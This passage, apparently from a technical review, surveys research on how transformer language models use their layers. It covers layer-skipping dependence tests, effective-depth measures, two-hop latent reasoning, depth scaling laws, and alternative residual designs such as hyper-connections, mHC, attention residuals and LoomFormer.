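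Self-repair is a form of dependence between layers, because backup heads and erasure neurons respond to the outputs of earlier components. Members of an ordinary ensemble do not respond to each other this way, so self-repair is evidence against pure ensemble averaging. But it does not establish composition, because a later head may do the same job as an earlier one instead of building on its result.

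Rushing and Nanda suggest that iterative refinement could explain such cases. If each layer acts to reduce the remaining error, a later head will do a job that an earlier head has left undone. As evidence, they note that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed. These heads also start copying names in the GPT-2 task if they receive the residual stream from the point where the original name movers read it. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output to its own input reduced that head's direct effect, as if the job were already done.

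They also informally observed that previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against this account. The induction head needs an intermediate result from the previous-token head, so repair may be weakest where one layer builds on another.

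## Do later layers build on earlier ones?

An induction head works only because an earlier head has recorded the previous token, so a transformer's later layers can clearly build on the results of earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's depth works this way, which is harder to establish. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and used mostly math problems because performance on math had dropped most in earlier deletion experiments.

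### How much each layer adds

They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the residual stream entering that layer. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

The direction of the contributions changed at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream. A negative value suggests that the layer partly erases the stream's existing content, and a positive value that it strengthens that content. A new feature in an unrelated direction would give a value near zero. After a short positive phase near the start, layers in the first half mostly erased, while layers after the middle mostly strengthened. The measure can miss new features, because a layer that adds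 one while strengthening an old one still has a positive cosine.

### Skipping a layer

Later layers can depend on a small contribution, so Csordás and colleagues also tested influence directly. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and compared what each later layer added in the two runs. If layer l adds u in the normal run and v in the other, the relative change is

|u − v| / |u|

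where the bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose that a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer s is missing. The difference is (0, 3), which has length 3, and (3, 4) has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that the later layer adds exactly the same thing without layer s.

For each pair of layers, they kept the largest value over all positions and prompts, in case some late layers matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the layers after it. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, even though it affected the current prediction about as much. The late layers therefore seem to be important for that prediction without depending much on one another.

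In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the changes at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few at the very top. The architecture partly explains this, since a layer's output can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers, and the last layers have few layers above them. But a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer model still has almost 40 above it, so the architecture doesn't explain a drop at that depth. In the logit lens, predictions also started to approach the final output at around the same depth.

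Skipping a layer can affect a distant layer indirectly, by changing the outputs of the layers in between. To find direct links, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and kept all the other layers as they were in the normal run. When they measured effects on later positions, they found a few strong links, sometimes between layers far apart. These links could belong to circuits that span several tokens, such as induction heads. This fits the possibility, raised by the layer-swapping experiments, that a few dependencies between layers are essential and many others are weak.

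Most of these results come from only ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters behaved similarly, and the effect was present but weaker in Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B was partly an exception, because its early layers hardly used one another's results from previous positions. It started to combine information from those positions only at around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of it.

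The pattern also appears in protein models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same kind of test to these models and reports that skipping later layers had little effect on the remaining computation, and that this pattern was more pronounced in larger models.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem in dependent steps, a problem with more steps should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarized how deep the important layers lie with a depth score:

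d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here l is the layer's number and eₗ is its importance, measured by its effect on later layers or predictions at future positions. For three layers with importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. They calculated it for math problems from the MATH dataset, grouped by difficulty, and for questions from MQuAKE, grouped by the number of facts to combine. With 20 examples in each group, the score did not increase with difficulty or with the number of facts.

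They also looked at individual problems by replacing the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average vector. If this changes the answer, the model still needs information from that token at that depth. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens, including those for the later steps, mattered until about the middle of the model. A model that worked through the steps in order should need the later numbers for longer than the earlier ones. The results for a two-hop question, which combines two facts, were less clear.

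In a final experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. They trained a separate map for every pair of layers, more than 1,300 in all. They found the best matches between layers at the same relative depth, such as the halfway points of the two models, and concluded that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

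This conclusion is based on one pair of models, which also differ in width. The prediction error measures how much of the whole vector a map misses, so a new feature that takes up little of the vector's length would barely increase the error, even if the deeper model relied on that feature.

By contrast, Csordás and colleagues found that small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps in the examples they inspected. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers, and when models were trained to predict only the answer, not the question. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic had only a marginal effect. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn to use more depth for later steps, but brief fine-tuning may not be enough to change a model pretrained on general text.

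### Three thresholds for effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these observations into numbers. They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between contributions and the stream changes from negative to positive
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
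- the layer where the five most likely tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
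| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The cosine measure changes little with model size, so larger models have more layers past the threshold. The other two measures rise somewhat from the smallest model to the 7B model, although both models have 28 layers.

Training for long chains of reasoning made little difference either. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For the 14B model on GSM8K, the three thresholds were at layers 30, 40 and 45 in the original and at 30, 39 and 44 in the reasoning version. Hu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models do better by working over longer texts rather than by computing more deeply for each token.

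Harder tasks did not consistently raise effective depth. In the original 14B model, the KL threshold was at layer 40 on both HellaSwag and GSM8K, and only at layer 42 on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest and the hardest of the three. But the measures can be erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In the 1.5B reasoning model, the same threshold was at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

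### When predictions form

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found large differences in depth between individual predictions. They used the tuned lens to decode four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed around 80% of these early predictions.

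Words such as "the" became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so near layer 20. In three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. The rest of a name is easier to predict once its first token is known.

A tuned lens could produce common tokens in early layers simply because its training favors them when the lens has little other information. To check this, Gupta and colleagues trained lenses that learned from the most common token only a thousandth as often. That token still dominated the early predictions, which makes it less likely that they result from the lens's training.

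Another experiment, by Gupta and colleagues, did not depend on the lens. While a model was answering a multiple-choice question, they replaced its internal state with one from a task where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter from A to D if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it in a later one. Models thus seem to settle on the possible answers before choosing between them.

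The studies use "depth" for several different quantities:

| Study | Measure | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Depth score | Late layers affect the computation or predictions at later positions |
| Hu and colleagues | Cosine threshold | Contributions go on opposing the stream until late |
| Hu and colleagues | Logit-lens thresholds | Intermediate predictions stay far from the final one until late |
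| Gupta and colleagues | First layer with the final token in first place | The lens cannot identify the final token until late |

Only the depth score comes from changing the model and measuring the effect. The other measures locate changes in the residual stream or in decoded predictions. Those changes may come from steps that depend on earlier ones or from many independent contributions. This is why the same 14B model can have an effective depth of 69% or 96% of its layers, depending on the measure.

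### Questions that combine two facts

Two-hop questions provide more direct evidence for composition. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then retrieve Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, searched for both names inside six models. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from the residual stream into a second prompt and lets the model describe what the vector represents. The table gives the average layer where each name first appeared when the model answered correctly:

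| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity appeared at the end of the song's title and the answer at the last token of the prompt. In every model, the bridge entity appeared in an earlier layer than the answer on average, as expected under composition. But Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46–75% of the correctly answered cases, so the models may have reached the other answers differently. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order, with the bridge entity well established by layer 5 and the probability of the answer rising afterward.

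These results conflict less with those of Csordás and colleagues than they seem to. In all six models, the answer first appeared by about the middle of the network. Up to that point, skipping a layer still strongly affects later ones. A model could combine the two facts in its first half and use the second half to turn the result into a prediction. Consistent with this, Biran and colleagues found that the sublayers that most directly promoted the predicted token were in the upper layers.

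They also examined cases where a model answered both single-fact questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. One explanation is that the model finds the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could retrieve the second fact. To test this, they copied the residual stream from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process it again. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers led to the right answer.

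The test is generous because it counts a question as fixed if any choice of layers works, and a researcher would not know in advance which layers to choose. The timing of the bridge entity also gives mixed support. In Llama 3 8B, the entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed cases, three layers later than in successful ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failed cases.

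### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question without combining two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, or because the country is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer when either the song's title or the word "performer" was left out.

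Invented facts give stronger control because a model cannot have seen them combined before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned such facts through fine-tuning. They failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are good evidence that models can combine facts within a single pass, though they do not do so reliably even when they have learned both facts.

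Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the intermediate steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which requires finding 86 and then radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These scores suggest that some models can take several dependent steps before producing a token, but they don't show which layers perform those steps.

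On longer questions, a model's final answer can appear in earlier layers than the intermediate results expected to come first. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as in the earlier study. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. When the answer appears first, the model can't have derived it from the bridge entity, unless Patchscopes detects bridge entities later than the model uses them.

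Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. This would help explain the flat depth scores, because Csordás and colleagues also used MQuAKE to vary the number of hops. If a model can reach a four-hop answer by association, the question does not require four dependent steps, so the score need not rise with the number of hops.

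### Interactions among several layers

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured dependence on ordinary text instead of on specially chosen questions. For two neighboring layers, they compared what the second adds with and without the first, which is the same difference that Csordás and colleagues used. For three layers, they isolated what appears only when all three are present:

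U = F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − F₀

F₁₂ is the result of applying only layers 1 and 2, F₀ is the unchanged input, and the other terms follow the same pattern. For the linear blocks described earlier, with gains of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, U is 0.006, which is exactly the contribution of the path through all three blocks. For nonlinear layers, U also includes the interactions that prevent the output from splitting into separate paths.

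They divided the length of U by the length of what the last layer in the group normally adds. In Pythia-1.4B, training raised this ratio from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs, from 0.14 to 0.52 for groups of three, and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six. The ratio increased in all seven models for every group size from two to six. In Pythia-410M, the interactions became concentrated in the early part of the model, which is also where the strong dependencies in Llama are.

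The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't the share of a layer's work that depends on the others. For six layers, U combines 32 versions of the last layer's output. If each version differed from the normal output by an unrelated vector 20% as long as that output, the ratio could still be about √32 × 0.2, or 1.1. A large value therefore doesn't prove that the model carries out a coherent six-step computation.

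To test whether the interactions matter, Kim and Lim subtracted U from the residual stream and compared the damage with that of subtracting a random vector of the same length. U did more damage in all 35 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. For groups of three, subtracting U multiplied perplexity by 809 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05. The random vector is a weak control, because most random directions have little to do with the features that later layers use. Still, the results count against the idea that the layers add nearly independent corrections.

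### Averages and rare inputs

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. If one token in 50 needs ten more layers than the rest, averaging over all tokens raises the measured depth by only 0.2 layers. The written solution to a very hard math problem may contain few tokens that need unusual depth, because many tokens are punctuation or common words and the model can write down intermediate results. This weakens Hu and colleagues' comparison of HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME.

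It does not explain the low influence of late layers in the skipping experiment, because Csordás and colleagues used the largest change at any position. This makes their result harder to dismiss for the inputs they tested, but those were only ten problems, which may not include the rare inputs on which late layers depend on one another.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about family relations, each ending with a question that takes one token to answer, to avoid averaging over long answers. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The main stories required chaining two to ten relations, so difficulty increased without changing the kind of task.

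In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to the easier stories began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier than answers to the harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and then restored its original internal state at a single layer, to test up to which layer the model's answer still depended on that state. In longer stories, information generally moved away from the changed word at earlier layers. This suggests that the models use more layers to combine the relations in longer stories, partly by starting sooner.

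These findings contradict the claim that depth never varies with difficulty, though the evidence from models without special training is limited. Information about the changed relation also reached the final token earlier in longer stories, but not when the stories contained a wider mix of relations.

The effect was clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. These models reached the answers to harder stories in later layers and used much more of their depth to combine information, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models fine-tuned with only small adjustments to the attention weights kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, but the logit lens showed their answers forming at similar depths for easy and hard stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that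 a general language model has to reserve some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens, which leaves fewer for long chains of relations.

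## What extra layers add

Experiments on a single trained model show how it uses its layers. Comparing models of different depths provides separate evidence, because each interpretation of depth predicts how quickly loss falls as models get deeper. Liu and colleagues tested these predictions in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* and concluded that most layers of language models reduce error by averaging.

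### What each interpretation predicts

Liu and colleagues compare composition and ensemble averaging with a strict form of iterative refinement, which they call procedural assembly. In this form, the residual stream follows a smooth path from its first state to its last, and each layer moves it one short step along that path.

If layers compose, simple inputs should need fewer of them, so the residual stream should stop changing early for some tokens. The early layers of a deeper model should compute the same things as those of a shallower one, and the additional layers should compute something new. If layers instead perform smooth refinement or averaging, the residual stream should keep changing through the middle of the model for nearly every token, and each layer should change it less in a deeper model.

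The three accounts also differ in two other ways:

| Interpretation | Neighboring corrections | Loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | No general prediction | Depends on the data |
| Smooth refinement | Point almost the same way | Proportional to 1/depth³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Need not be closely aligned | Proportional to 1/depth |

### Small, even updates

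To test the first predictions, Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, each middle layer turned it by a similar angle, roughly 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, the stream stopped changing early. The predictions at these tokens were not especially easy, although composition would suggest that they should be. The tokens that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents.

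Across Pythia models of different sizes, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Neighboring corrections were also close to perpendicular, which is evidence against a smooth path. Qwen 2.5 and Meta's OPT models behaved similarly, although the last few OPT layers seemed to do something different from the rest.

Layers doing similar work can add nearly unrelated vectors if their errors are large. Suppose each layer adds a correction made up of a shared part of length 1 and an independent error of length 3. The cosine similarity between two corrections is then only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. But in the average of 100 such corrections, the shared part still has length 1, while the error shrinks to 0.3.

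The measurements are evidence that most of the change in the residual stream does not come from later layers building on the outputs of earlier ones. A few such dependencies could still be important, because even a small correction to the stream can be essential.

### Fitting the loss

Liu and colleagues then looked for the effect of depth in the losses of trained models. They assumed that width, depth and training data each contribute a separate term:

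L = A/mᵅ + B/ℓᵝ + C/Dᵞ + L₀

Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that would remain in an unlimited model. The seven constants were fitted to the 203 results from the Chinchilla models that remained after excluding the 40 with the highest losses, most of which came from early in training.

The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss due to limited depth. The exponents for width and data were 0.98 ± 0.08 and 0.30 ± 0.01. The formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average and were about as accurate on results held out of the fit. Since the first and last layers behave differently from the others, Liu and colleagues also tried ℓ − 2 in place of ℓ, which gave an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2.

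These margins exclude an exponent of 3, but they are too wide to distinguish 1 from 1.5. Refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the data gave a much tighter estimate, with a mean of 1.01 and a spread of 0.02. Both estimates rely on the assumed formula to separate the effects of depth and width, which is hard to do reliably because the wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper.

If the exponents for width (m) and depth (ℓ) are both 1, increasing the two in the same proportion gives the lowest loss at a given model size, because the number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ. The loss due to limited size then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters. That exponent of 0.33 is close to the 0.34 that the Chinchilla project measured.

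### Why averaging gives 1/depth

Suppose each of ℓ layers estimates the whole correction the network should make and adds 1/ℓ of its estimate to the residual stream. The stream then receives the average of the estimates. If their errors are independent and have typical size σ, the average has an error of about σ/√ℓ, so quadrupling the number of layers halves the error.

The loss depends on the square of this error. At the ideal final state the loss is at its minimum, so its slope there is zero, and a small error e raises it by about ce², where c measures how sharply the loss curves. Substituting σ/√ℓ for e gives

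excess loss ≈ cσ²/ℓ

The result holds only if the layers' errors are independent. If every layer made the same error, averaging more layers would not reduce it. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.1, the excess loss could never fall below a tenth of its value for one layer.

### Why a smooth path gives 1/depth³

For smooth refinement, Liu and colleagues treat depth as time running from 0 to 1. Each layer is a step of length 1/ℓ:

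new state = old state + rate/ℓ

The layer moves the stream at a fixed rate for the whole step, but the rate along the ideal path keeps changing. Over a step of length 1/ℓ, the ideal rate changes by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ. Multiplying that change by the step length gives an error proportional to 1/ℓ² for the step.

The total error after ℓ steps depends on the directions of the separate errors. If they all point the same way, they add up to ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ. If they are independent, they add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5. Squaring the total error gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ² in the first case and 1/ℓ³ in the second case, which Liu and colleagues consider typical.

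A simple example produces the first case. Suppose a number should follow the curve s² as s goes from 0 to 1, so its rate of change is 2s. If each step uses the rate at its start, every step falls short because the rate rises during the step. Ten steps reach 0.9 and a hundred reach 0.99. With ℓ steps the shortfall is 1/ℓ, and the excess loss is proportional to its square, 1/ℓ². An exponent of 3 therefore requires independent errors as well as a smooth path.

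It also requires full training. A layer that has learned its rate imperfectly adds an error proportional to the length of its step, 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, their total over ℓ layers is proportional to 1/√ℓ, and the excess loss is proportional to 1/ℓ, as in averaging. An exponent of 1 could thus come from smooth refinement that a network has not finished learning.

### The teacher-student test

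Liu and colleagues tested which exponents occur in practice by training small residual networks with 6 to 48 MLP blocks (the students) to reproduce the outputs of a random network with 128 blocks (the teacher). Students and teachers had the same width, so differences between students came from depth.

Some teachers repeated one block 128 times, which moved the signal along a smooth path. Others had independent random weights in every block, so the signal moved more like a random walk. Liu and colleagues also varied how sharply the teachers' output probabilities peaked.

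With the random-walk teachers, the depth exponent was close to 1 however sharp the outputs were. With the smooth teachers, it was near 3 for spread-out probabilities and fell to about 1 for sharply peaked ones. Students learned peaked outputs slowly, and their loss was still falling when training stopped. In the runs that converged, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 by the end. These results match both derivations.

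The students of random-walk teachers also resembled language models in their internal states. Their layers made small, similarly sized updates that were inversely proportional to depth, and neighboring corrections were nearly perpendicular. This resemblance and the exponent of about 1 are the main argument for averaging in language models.

The argument has a weak point, because smooth refinement also gave an exponent of 1 when training was unfinished and the probabilities to be predicted were sharply peaked, as they often are for language models. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because they are interested in the effect of depth after training has converged. But their formula for language models has no term for an interaction between depth and training, so the fit cannot show whether one exists. The nearly perpendicular corrections are better evidence against a smooth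 path.

### Averaging within groups of layers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed the loss formula rather than deriving it, and that they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar internal states. Their measurements are also statistical and do not identify what any one layer does.

They reject the idea that each additional layer handles its own level of abstraction. A weaker form of composition is still possible, in which layers form groups with different jobs and later groups depend on earlier ones. A deeper model would then have more layers in each group, and its loss would fall mainly because the layers within a group average out their errors. Adding layers would therefore have the same effect on the loss as in pure averaging.

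Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the model fail, and then restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the state helped in two separate regions. In the first, earlier layers combined the tokens of the name and retrieved related facts. In the second, later layers used "downtown" to select the city. Within each region the benefit varied irregularly from layer to layer, which suggests that the information was spread over several layers.

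A single prompt cannot show how common such groups are, but the idea fits the earlier experiments on two-hop questions. It also means that the depth exponent measures what the last few added layers contribute, which can differ from how the model computes its answer.

### Changing the skip route

Liu and colleagues suggest that the residual architecture could be partly responsible for layers averaging, and that a more efficient design would encourage them to compose. Several research groups have replaced the architecture's plain sum with learned connections, which makes it possible to test this suggestion.

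A lower loss does not by itself show that a new route makes layers compose more. The route could also lower the loss by making training easier, letting the model store more information between layers, or improving the averaging. Showing more composition would require evidence that later layers depend more on earlier results.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the residual stream with several parallel streams, usually four. If X is the list of streams, a layer computes

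X′ = AX + bF(aX)

The weights a combine the streams into one input of the usual width for the layer F. The weights b determine how much of F's output goes to each stream, and the matrix A mixes the old streams with one another. All these weights can depend on the input.

For example, two streams might hold the numbers 4 and 2. If a is (0.5, 0.5), the layer receives 3. Suppose it outputs 5 and b is (1, 0), so the whole output goes to the first stream. If A mixes nine tenths of each stream with one tenth of the other, the old values become 3.8 and 2.2, and the new streams hold 8.8 and 2.2. An ordinary residual block has only one stream, and its A is fixed at 1.

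Most of the benefit comes from the mixing matrix A. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that learning only this matrix lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for learning all three sets of weights.

But the mixing matrix also makes large models unstable. A signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by all their mixing matrices, and nothing keeps the product of those matrices close to 1. If each matrix amplified the signal by just 10%, 84 of them would amplify it 3,000-fold. Xie and colleagues found almost that much amplification in a model with 27 billion parameters, and its loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000.

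Their constrained version, mHC, allows only matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a matrix redistributes the signal among the streams but cannot amplify it, and the same is true of any product of these matrices. The model obtains one by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a positive matrix. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, so the sums differ slightly from 1, and the greatest amplification across the model was about 1.6.

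They compared three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and DROP tests reasoning about a text:

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

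mHC also lowered the final training loss by 0.021 compared with the ordinary model, and added 6.7% to the training time. DeepSeek has since adopted it, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that series of models, confirms.

Scores on BBH and GSM8K rose much more than scores on HellaSwag, as one might expect if the layers had learned to take more steps that depend on earlier ones, though MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, also rose by more than four points. The benchmarks show that the model improved, but Xie and colleagues did not test whether its layers depend more on one another.

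### Attention over earlier layers

Attention residuals let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers. As González-Martínez and colleagues describe, each layer has a learned query, which the model compares with the embedding and every earlier output at the same token position. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer receives the weighted sum. The model normalizes the earlier outputs before scoring them, so that a vector does not score highly merely because it is long.

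If the embedding and the outputs of the first two layers have scores of 0, 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the third layer mostly receives the first layer's output.

In *Attention Residuals*, Kimi Team (2026) trained a model of this kind on 1.4 trillion tokens, with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It did better on every evaluation task, and its output sizes and gradients were more uniform across layers. This uniformity means that late layers can have more influence, but it doesn't show that they use earlier results in new ways.

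The full version must keep the output of every earlier layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another language model, estimates that a simple implementation would triple the memory needed to save internal states during training. That model instead uses the block version, which sums the outputs within each group of layers and lets later layers attend to those sums.

*DeepCrossAttention* (2025) gives the queries, keys and values of an attention sublayer separate mixtures of earlier layers' outputs. A head could therefore compute its attention pattern from one layer's output and move information from another's. This corresponds to the difference between Q-, K- and V-composition in small transformers, but a trained model may not use the option.

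### LoomFormer

In all these designs, a layer's heads share the same routes. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each head select which earlier heads to read from, separately at every token.

An ordinary transformer cannot do this because the virtual weights between heads are fixed after training. It can only turn off a whole head, usually by making it attend to an uninformative token called an attention sink. Suppose heads 1 and 2 both have virtual weights to heads 3 and 4, but only the connections from head 1 to head 3 and from head 2 to head 4 are useful for the current token. All four heads must be active, so the two unwanted connections are active as well.

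Xiao and colleagues add a second residual stream that works as a small memory with numbered slots. Each head writes its output to the slots using a key and reads from them using a query, and the model computes both from the ordinary stream. Suppose one head writes 5 with the key (1, 0) and another writes 7 with the key (0, 1). A later head reads 5 if its query is (1, 0) and 7 if its query is (0, 1). Its query can change at the next token. By default there are two slots per head in a layer, so outputs have to share slots when many heads write at once.

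The resulting architecture, LoomFormer, had the lowest loss in every comparison. With 1.4 billion parameters, it reduced the loss from 2.101 to 1.979 while using 2.8% more computation. At smaller sizes, an ordinary transformer needed more than three times LoomFormer's training compute to match its loss, and models with hyper-connections, mHC or attention residuals needed about twice LoomFormer's compute or more. A version with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 59.9% on ten benchmarks, the same as Pythia-12B and 3.6 points above Pythia-2.8B. LoomFormer trained at 89–92% of an ordinary transformer's speed, a larger slowdown than would be expected from the extra computation.

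Part of the gain comes from choosing connections anew at each token. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the changing keys and queries with fixed ones, the model lost 44% of its advantage. The remaining 56% comes from the second stream and the other changes.

They also counted the active heads, those that did not mainly attend to a sink. In the upper half of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, 74.4% of heads were active, compared with 22.9% in Pythia-2.8B. A version of Pythia with mHC had 17.7% of these heads active but scored 2.5 points higher than Pythia-2.8B on the benchmarks, so a model can improve without using more of its late heads.

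LoomFormer's active heads and changing connections show that it moves information between layers in more varied ways. They do not establish whether its late layers depend on longer chains of earlier results, and the main experiments do not skip or swap layers to test this.

### Loss and dependence measured together

In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested loss and dependence in ten designs. They trained models with about 400 million parameters and 16 to 70 layers, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the size constant. They trained each design at its own best learning rate and used the same training data for all of them.

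To measure dependence, they skipped one layer and calculated the relative change in what a later layer did, as Csordás and colleagues had done. They also swapped pairs of layers and measured the change in loss. The last two columns show how many pairs in the last three quarters of a 32-layer model had a strong effect, which they defined as a relative change above 0.45 for skipping and a change in loss of more than 15% for swapping:

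| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effect of skipping | Strong effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The ordinary model got worse when it was made deeper and narrower, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers. The late layers in those two models also depended more on one another and on the order they were in. LayerNorm Scaling, which changes only the normalization to counter the curse of depth, produced neither a consistent gain from depth nor many strong dependencies between layers.

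This is the best evidence that the plain sum limits how well a model uses its depth. Deeper models of the same size need more computation, and processing a long prompt takes almost 50% more with 70 layers than with 16. But the ordinary models also used this extra computation and did not benefit from it.

The dependence scores are harder to compare across designs. In an ordinary residual network, the difference between two successive states is what one layer adds. With attention residuals, each state is a new mixture of earlier outputs, so the difference also includes changes in the learned mixing weights. Swapping layers can disrupt this mixing as well as the order of the computations. Some of the higher scores may therefore reflect sensitivity to disrupted mixing rather than longer chains of dependent steps.

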